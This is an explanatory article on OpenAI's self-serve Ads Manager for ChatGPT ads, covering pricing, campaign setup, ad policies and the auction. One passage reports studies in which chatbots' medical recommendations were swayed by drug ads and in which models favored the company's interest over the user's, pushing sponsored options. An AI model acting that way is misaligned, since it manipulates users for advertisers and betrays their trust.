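# OpenAI's self-serve tool for buying ChatGPT ads, and the small businesses that use it

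## Self-serve advertising and the ads in ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI began letting businesses in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa buy ChatGPT ads through Ads Manager, a web portal where businesses set up, pay for and track their own ads. Businesses in the United States had been able to use it since May. OpenAI's announcement, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), put the company's ad revenue at a $1 billion annualized run rate and called small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs) "a material share of the business", without stating that share or defining SMBs by size.

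In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Harvard audience that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. It explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads help fund the extensive infrastructure needed to serve hundreds of millions of people who pay little or nothing. By late October, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

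### What an ad looks like and who sees it

The standard ChatGPT ad is a small card, marked as sponsored, below the chatbot's answer. It has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of text, an image and a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI's sign-up page for businesses, *Advertise in ChatGPT*, shows a typical example in which a card from a supplier of cedar privacy panels appears under a conversation about building a backyard fence.

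Deda's employer, SE Ranking, which sells software for search marketing, ran 50,006 commercially oriented prompts through ChatGPT in the United States on July 23, 2026. Ads appeared on 12,974 of them, about 26%. Every ad was below the answer, with no competitor's ad alongside it. In AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search, 71% of the ads SE Ranking had collected earlier came in pairs.

OpenAI has since added other ad formats. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad talk with the business's own AI agent (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format in October that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Later that month, OpenAI widened the standard card and opened multi-image ads to all advertisers, Schwartz reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image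 Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026).

ChatGPT may show ads to people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, which cost $8 a month when it became available in the United States in January. Subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu see no ads. OpenAI also withholds ads from accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI considers the age a user states and also uses a model to estimate age from signals such as how old the account is, when the user is active and what they talk about.

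The February test covered only logged-in users. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, advertisers in the United States could reach logged-out visitors too. OpenAI shows those visitors only ads suitable for all audiences. Temporary Chats, which don't use ChatGPT's memory, carry no ads. Free users can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and no image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, don't have that option. To avoid ads, they have to pay for a higher plan or drop back to Free and switch ads off there.

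Advertisers therefore often can't reach ChatGPT's keenest users. Vadym Hryshchenko, who buys ads for SE Ranking, found that the more closely someone matched his firm's ideal customer, the more likely they were to be on an ad-free plan. This matters more to a firm selling software to professionals than to one selling fence panels.

### OpenAI's ads principles, and outside tests of them

OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) before it showed any ads. Two are statements of purpose: ads should serve the company's mission by widening access to AI, and OpenAI will put user trust ahead of revenue and not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The other three are closer to promises that can be checked. OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers, that advertisers do not see conversations and are not sold user data, and that users control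 personalization and will always have some way to avoid ads.

OpenAI keeps conversations from advertisers, but its own ad system uses them. The subject of the current chat is a main input in choosing the ad. If personalization is on, the system may also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. Turning it off removes those inputs, but the system still uses the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a user who asks for help choosing a mattress and gets an ad based on that question, a rough location and the type of device. OpenAI did not offer personalized ads at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

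Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks. They see what a user writes only when the user chooses to message them through an ad.

Part of OpenAI's claim about answers is that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT by default has no access to the ad below its reply. To discuss an ad, a user must first share it through the "Ask ChatGPT" menu item. *Ads for Agents* (2026) describes a different kind of ad, placed inside the results that outside software tools return to an AI agent, where the model processes the ad along with everything else.

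This separation matters because ads can influence the answers of models that read them. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company's interest conflicted with the user's, most models favored the company's interest in many of the situations tested. GPT 5.1, an older OpenAI model, disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time. However, research reviewed in *Ads for Agents* found that a "Sponsored" label makes an AI agent less likely to pick an item. OpenAI says the separation holds, and none of these experiments tested ChatGPT's live ads, but they are evidence of what could happen if it failed.

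SE Ranking's data offer a partial check on that claim. Deda looked at whether each advertiser also appeared in the answer above its ad. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website as a source in 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. The exact page in the ad was among the sources in 12 of nearly 13,000 cases. Buying an ad therefore does not routinely get an advertiser into the answer.

It's still a weak test of independence. Some advertisers would have been cited anyway, and nobody knows what the 3.63% would have been without the ads. A better experiment would give ChatGPT the same prompts before and after a company starts advertising, and compare the results with those for similar companies that never advertise. Even that could miss a bias introduced in training. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that without access to the training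 data or the later fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether OpenAI has tilted answers toward a product.

Four academics, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, ran the other large outside study. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers over more than 127,000 conversations. They too found the ads "clearly separated" from the text of the answers. This supports the claim about layout but doesn't settle the one about influence.

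More surprisingly, accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% for an extra $10,000. The researchers could not tell why. Advertisers' targeting might explain it, or differences in what the simulated users talked about, and the study is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately aims ads at poorer people. The researchers found no significant link between race and seeing ads, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

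OpenAI also wrote in January that ads would not be eligible to run near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". SE Ranking nonetheless got ads in ChatGPT on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, and on 28.76% of those it classed as news and politics. These figures are weaker evidence of a broken commitment than they appear, because the prompts were commercial and many in the news group were about newspaper subscriptions. OpenAI's current help page also says "personal health" rather than "health", and the company accepts some health advertisers that meet its criteria. The exclusion therefore allows a good deal of health advertising, which readers of the January version might not have expected.

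### Managed sales and self-serve buying

Advertisers can buy ChatGPT ads through managed sales or a self-serve tool. In managed sales, they deal with OpenAI's sales team or an agency. OpenAI started this way with a small group of advertisers, then brought in agency groups such as Omnicom and WPP. These agencies help with budgets, bids and the ads themselves, while OpenAI's system controls where the ads appear.

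In self-serve buying, the advertiser sets up and runs a campaign through a tool, without a salesperson. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) lists the steps in Ads Manager: register, add a payment method, set a budget and bids, upload the ads, launch the campaign and track the results.

Small firms need self-serve buying because serving them through salespeople costs too much. Suppose a shop spends $300 a month on ads, or $3,600 a year, and a salesperson costs the seller $100,000 a year. The entire ad spending of 28 such shops would barely cover that salary alone. Sellers with a sales team therefore tend to set a minimum. OpenAI's was $50,000, which the shop in this example would have needed almost 14 years to spend. OpenAI dropped the minimum to attract smaller advertisers, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*.

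Agencies don't solve the problem, because they also charge for their time. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said the tool would most help businesses that can't afford to hand their ad buying to big agencies. These businesses save on fees, but the owner or an employee with spare time must write the ad, choose a bid and work out whether it was worth the money. OpenAI reserves its sales support for larger advertisers, though it has offered new advertisers a $500 credit once they spend $500 of their own.

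Not all self-serve buyers are small businesses, though. OpenAI built Ads Manager for "companies of all sizes", and a global brand can use it as easily as a bakery can, so the number of accounts would not show how many small businesses use it.

### The basic pricing terms

A few terms recur in discussions of what ChatGPT ads cost. The fence supplier serves as an example here, and its prices are invented unless a source is named.

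An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. If the supplier's card appears 10,000 times in a month, it has received 10,000 impressions, even if some people saw it twice.

CPM, short for "cost per mille", is the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $20, the supplier's 10,000 impressions cost $200.

Cost per click (CPC) is the price of one click on the ad. SE Ranking's own campaigns drew 1,263 clicks from just over 97,000 impressions, a rate of 1.3%. At that rate the supplier would get 130 clicks, which would cost $390 at $3 each. In its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI suggests that beginners set a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

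CPM looks cheaper on these numbers. Multiplying the price per click by the click rate and then by 1,000 gives the cost of CPC per thousand impressions. Here that is $3 × 0.013 × 1,000 = $39, nearly twice the $20 CPM. But with CPM, the supplier bears the risk that people ignore the ad. If only 20 people click, the supplier pays $60 under CPC but still pays $200 under CPM.

A conversion is an action that the advertiser wants a visitor to take after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. If 5 of the 130 visitors order panels, the supplier has paid $78 per conversion and makes a profit only if the average order earns more than that.

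The last term, annualized run rate, is the seller's revenue at the current monthly pace multiplied by twelve, so $1 billion corresponds to about $83 million a month. It is "not revenue already booked", as the technology site tbreak put it. OpenAI had been selling ads for less than seven months when it announced the figure, so even if every month had matched the latest, the total would have been less than $600 million.

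## February to May 2026: from a trial for large brands to a self-serve tool in the United States

When OpenAI began showing ads on February 9, most businesses could not buy them. OpenAI picked the advertisers and mainly approached "the biggest of the big" brands, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* Target, Ford and Adobe were among the first advertisers. OpenAI wanted each advertiser to commit at least $200,000. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked four clients of Adthena, a search-advertising software firm, for about $250,000 each.

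OpenAI sold the ads only by the impression, at $60 per thousand (CPM). At that price, $200,000 bought about 3.3 million impressions, a reasonable order for a company like Ford but of no use to a small business such as a dry cleaner. The price was also above the average CPMs reported in Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’*, which were $4.82 on Facebook, $10.33 on Google's display network and $39.19 on LinkedIn. OpenAI justified the higher price by saying that people using ChatGPT are often deciding what to buy.

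Advertisers had to buy ads manually, by phoning OpenAI's representatives and sending them spreadsheets and emails, according to an ad executive quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers*. They received a weekly spreadsheet of figures such as views and clicks, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in March (Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Continues To Expand Ads in ChatGPT and Tests Ads Manager*, 2026).

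Nine weeks into the trial, the price had fallen. The ad agency Jellyfish was seeing average CPMs closer to $45, and a buyer going through the ad technology company Criteo reported $25 to $35. ChatGPT had no live auction yet, so competing bids can't explain the drop. In early April, OpenAI also cut the minimum commitment to $50,000. One executive with clients in the trial told Digiday that advertisers paid only for ads that ran, and that volume was still limited.

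The revenue figures from late March fit that remark. Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*, reported for Reuters that the trial had more than 600 advertisers and had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. Six weeks at that pace would bring in about $11.5 million, or roughly $19,000 per advertiser, less than a tenth of the original minimum. Some advertisers had joined late, so the average is a rough guide. OpenAI also told Reuters that fewer than 20% of users saw an ad on a given day, although about 85% were eligible to see one.

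OpenAI added that nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads. The Reuters story doesn't explain whom OpenAI asked, or how. Most of these businesses couldn't afford the minimum spend at the time.

### Tests in March and April, launch in May

Reports from the spring disagree about when Ads Manager arrived, because OpenAI tested it in stages. It began testing a dashboard with a small group of partners on March 11, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ads manager is live and the barrier to entry just dropped* (2026). In early April, it gave an early version to a handful of advertisers in the trial. PPC Land's headline and Digiday's *OpenAI has quietly launched its ads manager* both refer to this April version, though OpenAI told Digiday that it had "not fully rolled out the ads manager platform". OpenAI launched the tool publicly on May 5.

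The April version did much less than the tool small businesses later got. It looked somewhat like Google Ads, but advertisers could pay only by the impression and target countries but not cities, according to Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI’s ads manager*. Its reports consisted of graphs of impressions and clicks. Still, testers could now follow and adjust a campaign without going back to OpenAI or an agency.

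OpenAI was changing the tool daily and showing different versions to different advertisers, so two reports covering the same two weeks can both be correct even if they conflict. By mid-April, for instance, some screenshots showed cost-per-click bids of $3 to $5 (The Next Web, *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*).

On May 5, OpenAI began opening Ads Manager, still in beta, to businesses of any size in the United States. It dropped the $50,000 minimum and offered CPC bidding alongside CPM. With CPC, small firms weren't charged for ads that nobody clicked, but their costs didn't necessarily fall. At SE Ranking's click rate, $5 a click works out to $65 per thousand impressions, more than the original $60 CPM.

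OpenAI kept its agency partners and the technology partners Adobe, Criteo, Kargo, Pacvue and StackAdapt, so advertisers could keep buying ChatGPT ads through software they already used for other ads. Some buyers came to prefer this to dealing with OpenAI directly, because firms such as Criteo had better technology for matching ads with users, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *OpenAI targets smaller advertisers in push to make ChatGPT ads pay off*.

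The same article, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was courting car washes and dry cleaners by late May. These businesses needed daily budgets and geographic targeting, which OpenAI added only after the launch, according to The Keyword. A car wash has little use for an ad that runs nationwide, so ending the minimum helped it little until it could choose where the ad appeared.

### Opening an account

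OpenAI kept adding to the tool after May, so the steps here are those of late 2026. A business owner signs in at ads.openai.com with a ChatGPT login. OpenAI's *Ads Manager Account Setup* describes two ways to continue. The owner can enter the business's website address, edit the ad that Ads Manager drafts from the site, and build it into a first campaign during sign-up. Or the owner can create the account and build a campaign later.

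The first route is quicker, but an ad made during sign-up can start running, and costing money, as soon as it passes review and billing is in place. The owner may not be able to choose a start date before publishing the first campaign. OpenAI warns advertisers not to publish just to reach the date settings, since the ads could start before they have set a schedule. According to OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*, the company won't normally refund someone merely for overlooking a clear notice that the ads would go live. Anyone who only wants to look around is better off taking the second route or pausing the campaign at once.

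At sign-up the owner types a single advertiser name, which Ads Manager uses in three places:

- The account name identifies the account inside Ads Manager.
- The brand name appears on the ad.
- The legal name is for billing and for verifying the business, and should be the company's registered name.

Many small firms trade under a name that isn't their registered one, so they need to correct the brand name or the legal name on their account, or both. It's best to do this before any ads are running, because changing the brand name stops the ads until OpenAI approves the new one, and changing the legal name restarts the review of the business. The owner cannot change the account's country, currency or time zone.

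OpenAI then has to verify the account. Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads Manager BETA is here* describes an identity check through Persona, an outside verification service, followed by a wait while OpenAI reviews the account. If verification is incomplete, a banner appears in Ads Manager and the ads may not run.

Most self-serve advertisers pay by credit card after their ads have run. OpenAI charges the card whenever unpaid spending reaches a set threshold, and charges any remainder at the end of the month. In OpenAI's example, the threshold starts at $25 and doubles after every two full payments. A campaign that spent $175 in its first week would produce charges of $25, $25, $50 and $50, leaving $25 to be charged later. OpenAI has a help entry explaining that matching charges are usually not a billing mistake. If a payment fails, the ads may stop until the advertiser settles the bill.

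### Building a campaign

Every campaign has three levels. The campaign itself sets the objective, budget, dates and places where the ads may appear. It contains one or more ad groups, each with its own theme, and each ad group contains the ads.

With the "Views" objective, an advertiser pays per thousand impressions (CPM), and with "Clicks", per click (CPC). With "Conversions", OpenAI's system looks for people likely to buy or sign up, but the advertiser still pays for clicks or impressions. An advertiser who picks the wrong objective has to create a new campaign.

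OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* lists the locations advertisers can target as countries and, where available, states, cities and postal codes. Some new accounts can advertise only in their home country at first. OpenAI may lift that restriction as an account builds up a history, but won't tell advertisers how much they need to spend to qualify. To confine a campaign to the United States, an advertiser has to select the United States explicitly, because excluding other countries is not enough.

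An ad group should cover one product or one kind of customer need. OpenAI's example is a plumber with one group for emergency repairs and another for preventive maintenance, since those customers need different ads and probably different web pages. The advertiser also sets a maximum bid for each ad group, which is the most it will pay per click or per thousand impressions in OpenAI's auction.

OpenAI's *Launch Campaigns* gives a limit of 50 characters for an ad's title and 100 for its text, but recommends 16 to 24 for the title and 32 to 48 for the text. The fence supplier from earlier could use "Cedar privacy panels" (20 characters) and "Pre-cut panels, delivered in a week." (36). The ad also needs a square image and a landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks.

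OpenAI reviews the ad before it can run. If an ad is marked "Not serving", the advertiser can hover over the status to see why, then edit and resubmit the ad or ask for another review. A common cause is a website that blocks OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that fetch its pages for checking (*OpenAI's Troubleshooting Common Issues*). A business that has blocked AI crawlers for other reasons may have to unblock OpenAI's before it can advertise.

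An approved ad may still take time to appear. OpenAI asks advertisers to wait at least 24 hours before reporting that a new campaign has had no impressions, unless there is an obvious fault. The counts of impressions and clicks update about every 15 minutes, but the spending figure can lag by seven or eight hours, so a dashboard that shows clicks and $0 spent is probably out of date. Ads can keep appearing for up to 24 hours after an advertiser pauses them, and the advertiser still pays for them.

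### Context hints

Advertisers write context hints for each ad group, which are short, plain-language descriptions of the conversations in which an ad would be useful. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives "running shoes" as an example of a weak hint and "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" as the better version.

The longer hint is better because it describes the buyer and the occasion as well as the product. A beginner asking ChatGPT for an eight-week training plan might not mention shoes, but the longer hint connects the shoes to that conversation. The shorter hint, "running shoes", adds almost nothing, since the ad and the landing page already show what the shop sells.

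A hint can also be too narrow. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance, *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*, recommends hints specific enough to describe a real need but broad enough to cover the different ways people might express it. The fence supplier might write "privacy panels for homeowners who want to screen a patio from neighbors". Garden sheds should have their own ad group and ads rather than being added to the same hint.

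Hints resemble the keywords of search advertising, and advertisers in the April test could paste in a list of keywords. On a search engine, however, an advertiser can bid on a phrase and limit its ad to searches that closely match it. ChatGPT users often write several sentences, and what they want may depend on something they said earlier. OpenAI's system compares the conversation with the hint, the ad's title and text, and the landing page. An ad can therefore appear in a conversation that contains none of the hint's words, or not appear even when all of them are present.

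A hint also doesn't restrict who sees the ad. A roofer who writes "homeowners in Denver" still needs to choose Denver in the campaign settings to limit the ad to that city. OpenAI has a tool called Negative Phrases for keeping ads away from particular subjects, but offers it only to advertisers that qualify. A small business may therefore be unable to rule out conversations where it doesn't want its ad to appear.

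Advertisers don't see conversations, so they can't check directly whether a hint worked. They can put different hints in different ad groups and compare the results, but this is slow with a small budget. If $175 a week buys 58 clicks at $3 each, two ad groups get about 29 clicks each, and a difference between them could easily be luck.

### What a daily budget allows

The minimum daily budget in the United States is $25, averaged over a week. According to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, a campaign can spend up to twice its daily budget on any one day and up to seven times that budget in a week. A campaign with a $25 budget can therefore spend up to $50 in a day and $175 in a week. OpenAI changed how daily budgets work in July, so guides written before then may be out of date.

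The week runs from Sunday to Saturday in the account's time zone. Suppose a restaurant sets a budget of $25 a day and its ads are popular early in the week. The campaign could spend $50 on each of Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the remaining $25 on Wednesday. The ads would then stop until the next Sunday, missing Friday and Saturday, when the restaurant most wants customers. A separate campaign with start and end dates around the weekend would avoid this.

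Changing the budget also changes the limits. If an advertiser raises a daily budget from $100 to $110, the most the campaign can spend that day becomes $220. OpenAI also recalculates the weekly limit for the rest of that week, starting from the time of the change.

An advertiser can instead set a total budget for the whole campaign, which caps spending more strictly. Ads Manager spreads the money over the campaign's dates, though not necessarily evenly. The advertiser can switch from a total budget to a daily one but can't switch back.

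Each budget covers only one campaign. Advertisers who pay by invoice can set a daily limit for the whole account, but OpenAI doesn't offer this to those who pay by card, which is how small businesses usually pay. Five campaigns with $25 budgets could spend a total of $250 in one day.

Even without the $50,000 minimum, some businesses still couldn't afford to run ChatGPT ads all year round. At $25 a day, a campaign costs about $750 a month. The shop in the earlier example, with $300 a month to spend on ads, could run one for 12 days a month.

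### Which businesses can advertise

Many small businesses, including wine shops, vape shops and cannabis dispensaries, can't use Ads Manager at all because OpenAI does not accept ads for what they sell. An estate agent can't advertise a particular house. The table gives the main rules from OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on November 20.

| What the ad is for | Rule |
|---|---|
| Household goods, local services, travel, entertainment, digital products, education | Allowed |
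| Legal services | Allowed for licensed professionals in the US; barred elsewhere |
| Dental and eye care, hospitals, medical tests, supplements, health insurance | Only advertisers OpenAI has approved, in the US; generally barred elsewhere |
| Bank accounts, credit cards, loans, mortgages, insurance, investing | Only advertisers OpenAI has approved, mainly in the US |
| Individual job openings, and homes for rent or sale | Barred, though platforms that carry such listings can advertise |
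| Alcohol, tobacco and vaping, recreational drugs, gambling, dating and adult services | Barred |
| Credit repair, debt settlement, bullion | Barred |
| Politics, and any ad from a government body | Barred |

The rules cover the landing page as well as the ad, so a restaurant's delivery ad breaks them if it links to a page for ordering alcohol. Advertisers need a website or public profile that OpenAI can review. An ad can't link straight to a messaging chat, which rules out a common way for very small firms to take orders. In September, OpenAI also made clear that it could refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It might refuse ads from a startup with a rival chatbot on those grounds, even though digital products are allowed.

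Accounts of when OpenAI let in health and finance advertisers conflict, partly because it changed two rules at different times, one on which conversations can show ads and one on who can advertise. In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. PPC Land reported that month that health and finance companies were still excluded from the trial. In June, Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared the policy page with a copy saved on April 29 and reported new wording that allowed OpenAI to approve finance, health and legal advertisers case by case.

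OpenAI then specified the eligible health and finance categories in an update that TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* dates to July 15. Lawyers had to wait until August. A report from July that describes health and finance advertisers as entirely excluded was therefore already out of date. These are the dates of the rules, though, and the first approved clinic or bank may have started later. OpenAI's February announcement added to the confusion. Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that the company had updated the post three times without changing it to match the new policy.

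### Conversations without ads, and how OpenAI reviews ads

OpenAI keeps all ads out of some conversations. Many of these are about subjects most brands would avoid anyway, such as graphic violence, terrorism, serious crime, sexual content or political campaigning. In others, the user may be vulnerable. These include conversations about a serious illness in the family, grief, loneliness, the risk of losing a home, severe money trouble, or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

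When deciding whether to show ads, OpenAI considers the subject of a conversation, how central that subject is, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Ads can still appear if a sensitive subject is mentioned only in passing, and they can be blocked even if the subject is presented as fiction. Under these rules, a user comparing mortgage rates could see a lender's ad, but someone about to lose their home should not. The system has to distinguish between these users based on what they type, and some people who have missed mortgage payments will ask about rates without mentioning it.

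Before an ad runs, OpenAI checks the advertiser for signs of fraud and then checks the ad's title, text, image and landing page. Automated systems, including large language models, do most of this work and pass some cases to human reviewers, depending on the severity of the risk and the system's confidence. An ad doesn't run if the systems can't read it or its landing page. OpenAI separately checks whether an approved ad suits a particular conversation.

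OpenAI bans scams, false endorsements, impersonation and exaggerated claims, but acknowledges that some bad ads will get through. It keeps monitoring ads after approving them, and users can report an ad from within ChatGPT. In serious cases it may pause the ad while it investigates, and it can close the accounts of advertisers who deceive people or repeatedly break the rules. The policy page doesn't say how many ads OpenAI rejects or removes after approval, or how long a removal takes. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how well the review works, which matters more with self-serve buying because OpenAI no longer chooses each advertiser itself.

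## May to August 2026: how the auction picks an ad and sets its price

In the first weeks of the trial, OpenAI set the price of ChatGPT ads. By the time Ads Manager opened to US businesses in May, OpenAI was using an auction. The price an advertiser pays now depends on its bid, other advertisers' bids and how well its ad fits the conversation.

### From a user's message to an ad

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to stop the neighbors from seeing onto a patio, then mentions renting the house and not being able to dig holes for posts. An ad can appear below the answer only if the user's plan and age allow it and OpenAI permits ads on the subject, as it does for patios.

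In an October 21 post listed on its *Engineering* page, OpenAI explained how its system then finds an ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can find an ad that shares no words with the conversation. A language model also interprets the conversation and suggests candidate ads.

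The system then rules out more ads. It would drop the fence supplier's ad if the ad targeted a different state, broke OpenAI's ad policies or belonged to a campaign that had used up its budget. The system also removes duplicates and checks how relevant each ad is and how likely users are to engage with it.

The auction then decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that "orchestrates" the process and runs the auctions, whereas EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the model, decides the placement and price. Both could be true if the model starts the auction but doesn't choose the price.

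The system can still drop the winning ad at the last moment if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late, since ChatGPT doesn't delay its answer for an ad. If the ad runs, another model writes a neutral introduction for it.

OpenAI says it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes". *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* and OpenAI's help pages list the signals it uses: the conversation, the ad's text, the landing page, the context hints and, where the country and the user's settings allow it, wider ChatGPT activity. OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight each signal gets. For the renter with the patio, a landing page about freestanding panels should help an ad's chances, but one that shows only panels set in concrete should not.

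### The relevance-weighted second-price auction

In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays about what the runner-up bid. The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads pricing* gives the example of an advertiser that bids up to $5 a click, beats a rival's $3.20 bid and pays just over $3.20. OpenAI's auction also weights bids by relevance, so the example holds only when the two ads are equally relevant.

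OpenAI has published no formula. The textbook form of such an auction multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to get a score, and the highest score wins. Relevance can be thought of as the chance that this user will click. Take two invented advertisers:

- A, a national home-improvement chain, bids $5 a click and has a relevance of 0.02. Its score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.
- B, the fence supplier, bids $3.50 and has a relevance of 0.04. Its score is 3.50 × 0.04 = 0.14.

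B wins although it bid less. It pays the lowest bid that would have matched A's score, which is 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = $2.50 a click.

The seller also earns more this way. If 4% of users click B's ad at $2.50 a click, the seller earns an average of 10 cents each time it shows the ad. If bids alone decided the auction, A would win and pay $3.50 a click, but only 2% of users would click, so the seller would average 7 cents.

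The next table keeps both bids the same and changes only B's relevance.

| B's relevance | B's score | Winner | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0875 | A | $4.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.105 | B | $3.33 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | B | $2.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | B | $2.00 |

A better ad therefore wins more auctions and costs less per click. B's bid doesn't affect the price as long as B wins. If B bid $2.60, it would still pay $2.50, and if it bid $2.40, it would lose.

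In the textbook auction, an advertiser's best bid is what a click is worth to it. If 5 of every 130 visitors order panels and the supplier earns $90 on each order, a click is worth about $3.46. But a firm whose budget runs out by Wednesday may get more clicks by bidding lower and winning only the cheaper auctions.

### What this means for a small firm with a precise offer

Because the auction weighs relevance as well as bids, a small firm can beat a richer rival. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* says that clear, specific ads that explain a practical benefit are more likely to be relevant. An ad that reads "Freestanding panels for renters" should do better with the patio user than a home-improvement chain's general ad, even if the small firm bids less.

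A larger advertiser's results provide some evidence for this. Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* reports that Hostinger, a web-hosting company, spent nearly $70,000 on ChatGPT ads and found that ads about specific uses did better than broad messages. But this means large companies can write specific ads too, and they have the staff to write many more of them. A very precise offer also suits fewer conversations, so the small firm may get cheap clicks but not many.

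The firm also depends on OpenAI's estimate of relevance, which can be wrong. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that the problem came after the click. An advertiser paying by the click pays for those visits too. Ads Manager doesn't show how relevance affected an auction's outcome, so an owner who loses can't tell whether to raise the bid or rewrite the ad.

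Advertisers may face little competition in many conversations. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two companies whose software places ads across many websites. Some of the space may have gone unused because no ad was relevant enough to the conversation, but some probably had few bidders or none. In the textbook auction, a lone bidder pays only the seller's minimum price.

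TechWyse's *OpenAI Tests Multi-Advertiser ChatGPT Ad Units* reports that OpenAI told advertisers in June it was starting a small test of placements shared by several advertisers, and that it would use second-price auctions for these too. A firm that would have come second could then still appear, though next to a competitor. SE Ranking found no such ads in its large July sample, so they were probably still rare.

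### Comparing a price per thousand impressions with a price per click

The Keyword says that campaigns bidding by the impression and by the click go through the same auction system. The earlier conversion from a click price to a CPM also works in reverse. At a CPM of $25 with one click per hundred impressions, a thousand impressions bring ten clicks, so each click costs $2.50. In general:

cost per click = CPM ÷ (1,000 × click rate)

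A $25 CPM works out to $5 a click if 0.5% of people click, and $1.25 if 2% do.

When Ads Manager opened in May, the default maximum bid for campaigns paying by the impression was $60 per thousand, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. That was the trial's original price. At one click per hundred impressions, it equals a bid of up to $6 a click, above the $3 to $5 that OpenAI suggests to those who bid by the click. An owner who pays by the impression and keeps the default could be bidding more than intended, although the auction might charge less.

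Search Engine Journal reported that Floyd Blaikie, who ran ads aimed at other businesses, paid an average of $64.34 per thousand impressions and had a click rate of 0.7%. With those figures, the formula gives $9.19 a click, close to the reported average of $9.29. Rounding in the click rate can explain the difference.

### Suggested bids and actual prices

Search Engine Journal warned that the suggested $3 to $5 isn't a typical price, though people often quote it as one. Ads Manager may show an advertiser whether its bid looks competitive, but OpenAI says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it doesn't yet have performance benchmarks by advertiser, industry or campaign type.

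Advertisers have published some of their own prices, which vary widely. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports the lowest price in the table below, from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, researchers in Vienna and Frankfurt. The other prices come from Search Engine Journal.

| Campaign | Total spending | Average cost per click |
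|---|---|---|
| Largest publicly known account, according to Kaiser and Schulze | Not given | $1.72 |
| Online shop with expensive products, reported by the agency Common Thread Collective | $9,620 | $4.41 |
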